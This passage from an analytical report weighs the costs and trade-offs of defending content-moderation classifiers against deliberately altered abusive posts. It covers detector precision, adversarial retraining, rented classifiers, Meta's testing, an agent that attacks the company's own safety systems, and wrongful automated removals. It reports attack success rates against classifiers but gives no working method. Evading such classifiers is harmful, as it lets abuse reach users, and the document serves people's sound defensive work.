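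The result also changes with the share of altered abuse. If 0.1% of posts are altered abuse, 23% of the strict detector's flags are correct, compared with fewer than 1% of the loose detector's. If a coordinated campaign raises the share to 5%, these figures rise to 94% and 30%. An operator might therefore loosen the threshold during a campaign and tighten it afterwards.

Operators rarely know what share of posts is altered abuse, because their classifier misses much of it. They can estimate the share by having people read a random sample of posts. If moderators read 1,000 posts and find ten that are altered abuse, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, and 60–85% of the strict detector's flags would be right. Even when the average false positive rate is low, the rate can be much higher for some users, such as people writing in a second language.

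### When adversarial training pays

The tweet classifier that Bespalov and colleagues trained on five attacks became much harder to evade, but its recall on ordinary tweets fell from 0.710 to 0.641. A rough estimate of how much altered abuse a classifier catches is its recall multiplied by the share of attacks that fail:

before training: 0.710 × (1 − 0.722) ≈ 0.20

after training: 0.641 × (1 − 0.061) ≈ 0.60

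Training therefore catches about 40 more of every 100 altered abusive posts and loses about 7 of every 100 ordinary ones. If altered abuse is r times as common as ordinary abuse, the classifier catches more abuse in total when

0.405 · r > 0.069, or r > 0.17

After training, the classifier catches 690 fewer of every 10,000 ordinary abusive posts. It also catches more altered posts, which makes up for that loss once there are about 1,700 of them. With 1,000 altered posts, it would catch 285 fewer abusive posts overall, and with 3,000 it would catch 525 more. In the detector example, where 10,000 posts are altered abuse, training would increase the number of abusive posts caught if the platform had fewer than about 59,000 ordinary ones.

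The 17% is only illustrative. It assumes that every altered post uses the tested attack and that recall for abuse equals the average recall across harmless, offensive and hateful tweets. The appendix by Bespalov and colleagues suggests that the original classifier caught far more abuse than that average implies. Their program attacked only tweets the classifier had labelled correctly, and it attacked 96.6% of the toxic test tweets.

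They don't give that percentage for the retrained classifier, so the break-even point could be well above or below 17%. If recall fell because the classifier confused offensive tweets with hateful ones, or flagged more harmless tweets, it missed no more abuse than before and retraining is worthwhile at any level of evasion. If the whole fall came from offensive tweets that the classifier now labels harmless, the break-even point is about 42%.

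An operator who knows which attack to expect may not lose any recall, because average recall fell only with the broader training. But attackers can switch to alterations that the training doesn't cover. If training improved detection of those by only ten points, with the same loss of recall, the break-even point would rise to 69%.

Real evasion can be above or below 17%. In the otome game communities on Weibo, people disguised nearly 40% of toxic passages, so disguised abuse was about two thirds as common as open abuse. But substitutions based on sound or appearance, the kind closest to what attack programs produce, were only about 8% as common as open abuse. In a community like this, adversarial training would probably need examples of local slang to be worth the loss.

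### Finding attacks, retraining and checking again

Machine-made attacks need little computing if the search is simple. Bespalov and colleagues' program took about seven minutes to attack some 2,000 toxic tweets and 16 minutes to attack about 5,300 Wikipedia comments, using graphics processors with a modest 16 gigabytes of memory. Examples written by people cost more. Kirk and colleagues paid somewhat less than £4 in wages per entry for their emoji project, so 2,000 new examples would cost up to £8,000.

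Testing a retrained classifier takes longer than testing the original, because each attack needs more tries. For the single-label Wikipedia classifier, the time rose from 16 to 59 minutes. A more thorough search takes longer but finds weaknesses that a quick one misses. Against the undefended tweet classifier, the quick search succeeded 72.2% of the time and took seven minutes, while a search that explored several partly altered versions of each tweet at once succeeded 90.1% of the time and took 49 minutes. Bespalov and colleagues report only quick searches against the retrained classifiers, so the 6.1% attack success rate they found may be too low.

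After every update, the operator has to test resistance to attacks and measure accuracy on ordinary posts again. It has to measure that accuracy separately for different dialects and target groups, since a defence can help some groups more than others. Retraining can also change the score of any post, so thresholds for review and removal may need adjusting. These checks and adjustments take people's time.

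A detector or repair step is easier to update because the classifier stays the same. If a new disguise appears, the operator can add a rule to the repair step or retrain the detector, and switch the change off if it causes too many false alarms. The classifier's scores don't change for posts that the new step leaves alone. The operator still needs to do some testing, since a bad repair rule can damage harmless posts.

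### Computing and delay for each post

Unlike adversarial training, every detector adds computation for each post. At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured on news texts, classifying a million texts would take about an hour, and running a detector on them would take between four hours with RTD-Guard and 44 hours with WDR.

The delay for a single text is between 14 and 157 milliseconds, which few users would notice, so the main expense is the extra machines. Most posts are shorter than news texts and should take less time. Having a language model write several rephrasings would take much longer, so an operator might have to publish the post first and check it afterwards.

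### Defences for a rented classifier

Many smaller services buy classification from another company. They send each post to the provider and get back a label or score, but they can't change the model, which limits their choice of defence.

| Defence | Can the operator update it without changing the classifier? | Does it work with a rented classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | Only if the provider does it or lets customers retrain the model |
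| Perplexity, DISP | Yes | Yes |
| RTD-Guard | Yes | Yes, if the provider returns scores; two requests per post |
| FGWS | Yes | As for RTD-Guard, but the operator has to get word counts from other texts |
| WDR | Yes | Yes, if the provider returns scores; about one request per word |
| Robust density | Yes, but any change to the classifier requires a refit | Usually not, because it needs internal features |
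| Repair of the text | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging over rephrasings | Yes | Yes, if the provider returns scores; one request per version |

If the provider charges per request, WDR would multiply the bill for a 20-word post by about 21, and averaging over four rephrasings would multiply it by five. Perplexity and DISP add no requests, but the operator has to run another model. Repair also adds no requests if the operator sends the provider only the repaired text.

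The provider may also update its classifier. A detector that relies on changes in the classifier's confidence could then produce more false alarms or miss more attacks, even though the operator has changed nothing. Regularly sending the provider a small set of altered and ordinary posts would help the operator notice this.

### How Meta tests its systems

Before Meta lets a new AI system make enforcement decisions, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It deploys the system only if it consistently does better than the current method. It then monitors accuracy and adjusts the model if problems appear. Meta also states that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can interpret fast-changing slang, code words and emoji.

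These checks would catch a system that does badly on ordinary posts. They reveal less about evasion unless the test posts include new disguises, because a model can beat human reviewers on average and still be easy to fool on purpose.

In October 2026, Meta also described an AI agent that attacks the company's own safety systems to find ways around them. Сизов (2026), in *Meta запустила ШІ інструменти для виявлення прихованих матеріалів про сексуальне насильство*, reports that the company hopes to discover new methods of abuse before they spread. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation*, also describes tests for weaknesses and evasion tactics.

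This partly addresses the criticism that defences are reactive, since the company can retrain on an attack before users discover it. It helps only if the agent finds the same attacks that users would, and neither article reports how many weaknesses the agent has found.

Better text classification isn't always enough. The same announcement describes how some advertisers buy harmless-looking ads that lead people to illegal material elsewhere. These ads may contain no altered text, in which case neither adversarial training nor a detector of alterations would help. According to Сизов, Meta now checks where these ads lead as well as what they contain, and can block the websites and act against the accounts behind them.

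CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, notes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, its submission to Meta's Oversight Board, that abuse can appear in usernames, comments and audio as well as in posts. A defence that covers only the text of posts misses abuse in those other places, and extending it to each of them adds to the cost.

### What the published figures measure

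Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) states that the company removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content between October and December 2025 and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. Сизов gives figures of 33.2 million pieces and over 97% for the first half of 2026.

These percentages count only the items that the company or its users found, so they don't measure recall. If the company finds 97 items itself and users report another three, the rate is 97% whether ten or 10,000 more items remain online.

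An outside count comes closer to measuring what the systems miss. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* identified 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms since February for websites that promise to undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on 1,616. The removal rate overstates how well moderation worked, because the ads had already reached millions of users. Indicator may also have missed some ads. Many of those it found came from repeat offenders that it considers easy to detect, so clever disguise doesn't explain all of Meta's misses.

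Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. Meta changed its rules and raised the confidence it requires for removal in the same period, so the increase doesn't show that more people are evading its classifiers.

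Meta mostly reports errors in relative terms. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, it found that its AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited content as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta doesn't specify whether that rate is the share of removals that are wrong or the share of innocent posts removed. If it is the share of removals, the number of wrongful removals would fall by only about a fifth, because total removals would double. If it is the share of innocent posts, the number would fall by the full 60%.

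According to company figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), language models that have replaced human reviewers make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. If reviewers got 10% of decisions wrong, the models would still get 8.7% wrong, or 87,000 in a million. Neither company figure is specific to altered posts.

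The change is also happening faster than Meta's announcement suggested. Meta (2026) said in March that it would introduce the new systems "over the next few years", but according to Wallace, the company aims to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories by the end of 2026. Some employees warned that this was too fast, with too little oversight. In November, Dobler (2026) reported in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* that Meta employees blamed AI moderation for wrongful removals.

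### Wrongful removals and appeals

Some false alarms do damage that a later correction can't undo. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. Wallace writes that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then the next day blamed an automated tool reading profiles and posts. The error therefore came from a system that watches for suspicious behaviour, not a text classifier, but a detector of altered or machine-written text could cause the same kind of harm.

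Fast human review limits such damage, but it takes staff. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts during the election, which Meta blamed on technical errors. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Meta gave the court a list of 17 measures. One was that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is feasible for two campaigns, but with the loose detector above, people would have to review 107,000 flags for every million posts within the same time limit.

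Appeals let users correct errors that the platform misses, but they add to the workload. If the operator in the first example removed every flagged post and one wronged user in 20 appealed, the loose threshold would produce 4,950 justified appeals and the strict one about 50. Successful appeals would undercount false alarms, since most wronged users in this example never appeal.

It isn't clear how much human attention appeals get in practice. Meta states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Both could be true if automated systems settle most cases before a person sees them. In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board found that the company's process for deactivating accounts raised "serious questions"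 about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

These claims would be easier to check with absolute error rates and the share of appeals that succeed, broken down by type of rule, but Meta gives neither in its account of the new systems. Wallace cites an October report in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.
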